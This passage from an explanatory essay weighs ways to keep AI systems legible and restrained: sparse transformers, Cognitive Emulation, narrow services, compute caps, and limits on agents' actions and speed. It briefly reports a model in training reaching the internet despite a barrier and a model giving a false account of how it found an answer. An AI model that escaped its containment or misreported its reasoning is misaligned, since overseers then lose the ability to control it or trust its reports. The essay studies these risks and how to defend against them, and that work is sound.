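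Rudin expects that a simple model can often replace a complex one, because very different models reach nearly the same accuracy on many datasets, and if there are a great many of them, some are probably simple. The argument works best for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and earlier offences. A single pixel means almost nothing, so rules about pixels wouldn't help anyone. For images, Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the heads of two birds. People can follow the comparison, but not how the network measures the similarity.

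She proposes only that nobody use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a legible model performs equally well. A hospital can check whether one does by testing both on the same records. It should also test whether its staff catch the legible model's mistakes, because people can overlook errors even in a model they can read. In the apartment experiment, people who could see the model's weights corrected its worst mistake less often than people who couldn't. Her rule doesn't apply where the black box performs better, as it does for nearly everything people do with language models.

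### A language model with most of its connections cut

Nobody can replace a language model with four rules, but it might be possible to train one that is easier to trace. OpenAI tested this idea directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). In an ordinary network, each unit connects to many others. The researchers forced most of the parameters to be zero, which in effect cut the corresponding connections.

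After each training step, the researchers kept the parameters furthest from zero in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. If they were keeping half of the four parameters 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −1.3, the result would be 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.3. They started with all the connections and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was left. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many other units. Spreading concepts this way is one reason ordinary networks are hard to read.

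The researchers trained the models on Python code. To see whether these models were easier to understand, they chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while the model still performed well, then counted the connections in the circuit formed by the remaining units. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model did the task badly.

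The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another identifies which kind it is. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the information about its kind from the second.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, for a list inside a list, with two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the model writes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. After ten text fragments, a nested list has two opening brackets and an average of 0.2, while a plain list has one and an average of 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But after 40 fragments, the nested list's average has dropped to 2/40, or 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket.

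Long lists did cause this mistake in the real model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had used the circuit to predict the mistake before they saw it, which is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram.

However, the researchers studied only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also knew which task each circuit performed. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. That would seriously limit an overseer looking for a problem nobody has thought of.

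### What the sparse models cost

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Better engineering could remove some of this overhead, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Cutting more connections makes a model of a given size easier to understand but less capable. This trade-off isn't fixed, because the researchers could improve both legibility and capability by widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero parameters. But they struggled to keep models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this difficulty and the extra computation as the method's main problems.

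Researchers have made some progress on smaller questions, such as whether a person can make sense of one parameter at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that this was possible for a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in sparse models, and for far fewer in an ordinary model. But the same parameter can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so someone who had correctly labelled every parameter might still be unable to predict what the model would do.

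Sparse models may be more useful alongside ordinary models than as replacements for them. Gao's team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into the activity of the other. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A second experiment, on punctuation at the end of a line, worked less well. The researchers suggest training such sparse models for narrow but important subjects such as deception. People could then use sparse models to inspect large models instead of having to keep models small.

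To replace ordinary models, sparse ones would have to stay legible while being capable enough that people want to use them. Gao's team hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", in which case cutting connections would not be enough to make them legible.

### Reasoning in human steps

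Another approach allows some opaque networks but arranges them so that people can follow the system's overall reasoning. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London AI safety company Conjecture, proposes systems that solve problems the way people do. A chess program of this kind would play well for the same reasons a good human player does.

Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anybody knowing how. It wants designers to use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is, much as the programming language Rust makes programmers label code that could misuse memory. The systems it proposes would copy the logic of human thought rather than the cells of the brain. Conjecture would keep their abilities within the human range, because laws and institutions already deal with people of that ability. As a test, an organisation should be able to replace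 some of its staff with these systems and go on behaving much as before.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) advises developers to avoid relying on the most intelligent model available, using autonomous agents, building big black boxes, or training one system to do a job from start to finish. It recommends combining small models for specific purposes with ordinary software, and letting people read and edit the steps.

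An insurer might use one model to find the date and amount in a claim, ordinary code to check that the policy was in force on that date, and a second model to compare the damage with the policy's exclusions. If the system wrongly refused a claim, a clerk could see which step had failed. Both models would still be opaque, but each would do a task narrow enough to test on thousands of old claims.

### Criticism, and what became of it

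Conjecture claimed that people have a lot of experience building safe, beneficial systems in the human range of ability. A commenter on Conjecture's post of the proposal on the Alignment Forum strongly disagreed, arguing that people don't know how to build a corporation whose leaders behave responsibly. The commenter cited AI companies' race to build powerful systems as an example. The commenter also pointed out that developers would have to understand what makes people safe before they could copy it.

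The limit on ability might also be easy to remove. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, said in a Future of Life Institute interview that he expected someone could make such a system superhuman just by changing some variables, and that this would be disastrous. The design would then be safe only if the people using it left those variables unchanged.

Limiting a system's ability doesn't limit how much it produces either. Ten thousand copies of a system that codes only as well as a competent programmer would produce more code than a company could review. Conjecture's advice against swarms of agents addresses this, but it is a separate restriction, and a business would have an obvious reason to drop it.

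Other critics expected developers to give up legibility whenever it limited what a system could do. Leahy replied that this is ultimately a problem for governments, since building a system that nobody can understand is a political choice. That may be right, but then the proposal needs regulation as well as engineering.

Outsiders had little chance to test the idea, because Conjecture withheld most technical details for fear of helping its competitors. The company had a staff of 20, according to Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*. By December 2024, full emulation of human reasoning was the last of five phases in the company's plans, which Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. An earlier phase involved teaching a model selected facts and checking how it generalised from each. Ideally the company would have started with an "empty" model that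 had learned patterns of reasoning but no facts, but it couldn't afford to train one.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Small companies close for many reasons, so its closure is only weak evidence against the idea. Anyone who revived the idea would have to build a system that does a skilled person's job at a competitive cost, then let outsiders try to predict its mistakes and remove its limits.

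### Many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that people could get the benefits of general AI from a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuit boards, and others would develop new services when people needed them. Together, the services could do almost anything without any single system needing long-term goals of its own.

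Drexler restricts the scope of each service's task, but he doesn't require the services to be small or legible, or even to stay within human ability. A good translation service needs broad knowledge of the world and may be far better than any person, but it doesn't need to plan beyond the document it is translating. He also expects services to check one another, with one proposing a design and others looking for faults.

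The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued against this kind of restraint in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He predicted that customers would prefer agents, because an agent that can choose its own actions will usually learn more and get more done than a tool that waits for instructions. Coding agents have largely proved him right. Developers gave tools to general models, and people now use the resulting agents for work ranging from small repairs to research. Drexler's picture is still partly right, since many of these agents pass narrow tasks to subagents.

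### Readable parts, unreadable whole

Both Conjecture's plan and Drexler's depend on people being able to follow what happens when the parts work together. Leahy and Alfour's example of how this can go wrong is Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing short programs that it could reuse inside later ones. Anyone who knows the programming language can read them. Some have sensible names, such as "craftChest", but others, such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2" and "catchFiveFishSafely", are oddly specific. If a library fills up with programs like these, a supervisor who has read them all may still be unable to guess which ones the system will combine.

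Even without AI, people can write software that programmers can read line by line but nobody understands as a whole. Leahy and Alfour retell an anonymous programmer's account of the code for Oracle's database, which has millions of lines and thousands of settings that affect one another in undocumented ways. According to the story, nobody understands all of it, so after any change the company runs millions of automatic tests and waits days for the results. The account is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but most programmers would recognise the problem.

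Dividing a system into parts, as in an airliner, helps people understand it only if the parts have few, well-defined connections. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged so many messages that limiting each agent's task would not by itself have made their joint behaviour easy to follow. A developer of narrow services would have to show that each service can communicate only through channels people have specified, and that people can predict what a new combination of services will do before they switch it on.

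### Caps on training compute

Governments could find it hard to judge whether a system is legible or its task is narrow, but they can more easily measure the computation used to train it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. He favours limits on computation because officials can count it and can more easily track the most advanced chips when only a few companies can make them. He is mainly worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would still allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these.

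The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty, partly by tracking chips.

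To see what these numbers allow, one can use a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × text fragments.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion fragments of text would take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁴, operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ is about one-twentieth of that amount, and Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ is about 50 times that amount.

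Neither limit is based on a measurement of what people can understand. Google DeepMind's researchers could only partly explain how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, handles multiple-choice questions. Training it took about 6 × 10²³ operations, which even the strict treaty would have allowed. Researchers had to work hard to explain networks with just 8,300 parameters, so no cap that allowed a useful language model would make its internals legible. Caps make more sense as a way to limit ability and give oversight time to catch up.

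### How much ability fits under a cap?

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed cap on computation permits more capable systems every year. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimated a smaller gain, a factor of 6,930. The individual improvements they tested in small models explained a gain of less than a factor of 100.

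They found that much of the difference comes from the switch to transformers, which helped large training runs far more than small ones. Progress in small models has therefore been much slower than people assumed. The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each average rate, for a run at the treaty's limit to match what a run at Aguirre's limit can do today. The two limits differ by a factor of 1,000.

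| Gain in efficiency, 2012–2023 | Average gain per year | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 2.5 times | 7.6 |
| 6,930 | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| 100 | 1.5 times | 16.5 |

A strict cap might therefore hold back ability for longer than the usual figures suggest. But these calculations cover training up to 2023, before developers got large gains from long chains of thought, and leave out distillation from larger models. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card were only 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any size.

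That gap might widen under a worldwide cap, because developers have trained small models partly on the outputs of large ones, and there would be no new large ones. But the capable models that companies have already published would remain available, and people could keep improving them.

Compute is a reasonable guide to ability among models trained in similar ways at about the same time, but a poor guide over a decade. The draft treaty deals with this by also restricting research that would make training more efficient. That is logical, but much harder to enforce than a limit on compute, because inspectors can find data centres more easily than they can detect research. A government that relied on a cap would need to test the most capable permitted models regularly, and lower the cap if supervisors could no longer check the models' work.

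### What people would give up

Restraint also means giving up some benefits, and how much is lost depends a lot on the form it takes. Rudin's rule sacrifices little, because it applies only where a legible model is just as good. A strict cap could delay medical and scientific advances that people badly want. Its supporters can reply that a delay is worth accepting if the alternative is a serious chance of losing control, and that people would keep the AI tools they already have. Whether the delay is worth accepting depends on how likely the loss of control is, and we can't work that out from the evidence about working memory or reading speed.

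In some cases, demanding legibility would give up a benefit for almost no gain in safety. If an AI system writes a proof in Lean, mathematicians can accept the theorem because they understand its statement and trust the checkers. They would be no more certain of the theorem if a simpler model had written the proof.

Competition is a bigger obstacle when restraint is expensive. A company that used sparse models would pay at least 100 times as much for the same ability, and customers would buy from its rivals. Regulation could remove this disadvantage within a country, and a treaty could do so between countries, but only if the rules covered most of the important developers and governments could catch cheaters.

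A more awkward objection is that some good reasoning can't be made legible. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, chose its moves partly by searching through possible continuations, which it could display to a person. It also used a neural network's estimate of how promising each position was. The network learned to make these estimates from an enormous number of games, and nobody can turn them into a short argument. If AlphaGo had been limited to moves that people could justify in words, it would have been a weaker player.

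Human experts can also be right without being able to say why. An experienced nurse, for example, may correctly sense that a patient is about to get worse. If the hospital insists on a reason, she may offer a plausible one that had little to do with her judgement. A doctor who then shows that this reason is mistaken could wrongly dismiss her warning. Pressure on AI systems to explain themselves could have the same effect. Haiku's false account of how it found a cosine shows that a model can already give an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

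People usually assess illegible judgement by its track record. A hospital can count how often the nurse's warnings prove correct, and do the same for a network's. Conjecture's plan allows for this, since it permits some Magic as long as designers know where it is. But a track record is useful only when there are plenty of past cases and the next case resembles them. An overseer could learn very little from it about an action that a system had never had the chance to take.

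### Limiting actions instead of size

For actions of that kind, people can restrict what a system may do, however large or opaque it is. *Human-controllable AI* describes three levels of authority. For low-risk work such as entering data, an AI system can decide by itself. For medium-risk work such as moderating online content, it may propose decisions under human supervision. For high-risk work such as controlling surgical robots, it should only assist the person who decides.

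The middle level looks the hardest to maintain. A large website may have to judge millions of posts a day, so mandatory supervision could easily turn into people approving decisions they haven't read. Limits like these help most when they reduce how much people must check. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are irreversible, such as payments to new suppliers. At ten minutes each, one person can review those 20 in 3 hours 20 minutes, while reviewing all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours.

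A limit on speed can serve the same purpose. A bank might delay every large transfer by an hour, or limit an agent to six an hour so that a person who spends ten minutes on each can keep up. The agent can still do everything else at full speed, so this delays far less work than slowing down the whole system, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

Limiting an agent's scope requires somebody to know which actions are dangerous. The danger is easy to recognize when the action is deleting the only copy of a database. But 500 emails that are each harmless could together persuade a company's customers of something false, and nobody can undo that. The more capable and general the agent is, the harder it is to list such combinations in advance, so limits on scope work best for agents with narrow jobs.

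The barriers also have to hold. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet despite the barrier, and a monitor caught it. Before relying on such limits, a developer would need to have its most capable models try to get around them in a setting where success does no harm, and repeat the test with each new model.
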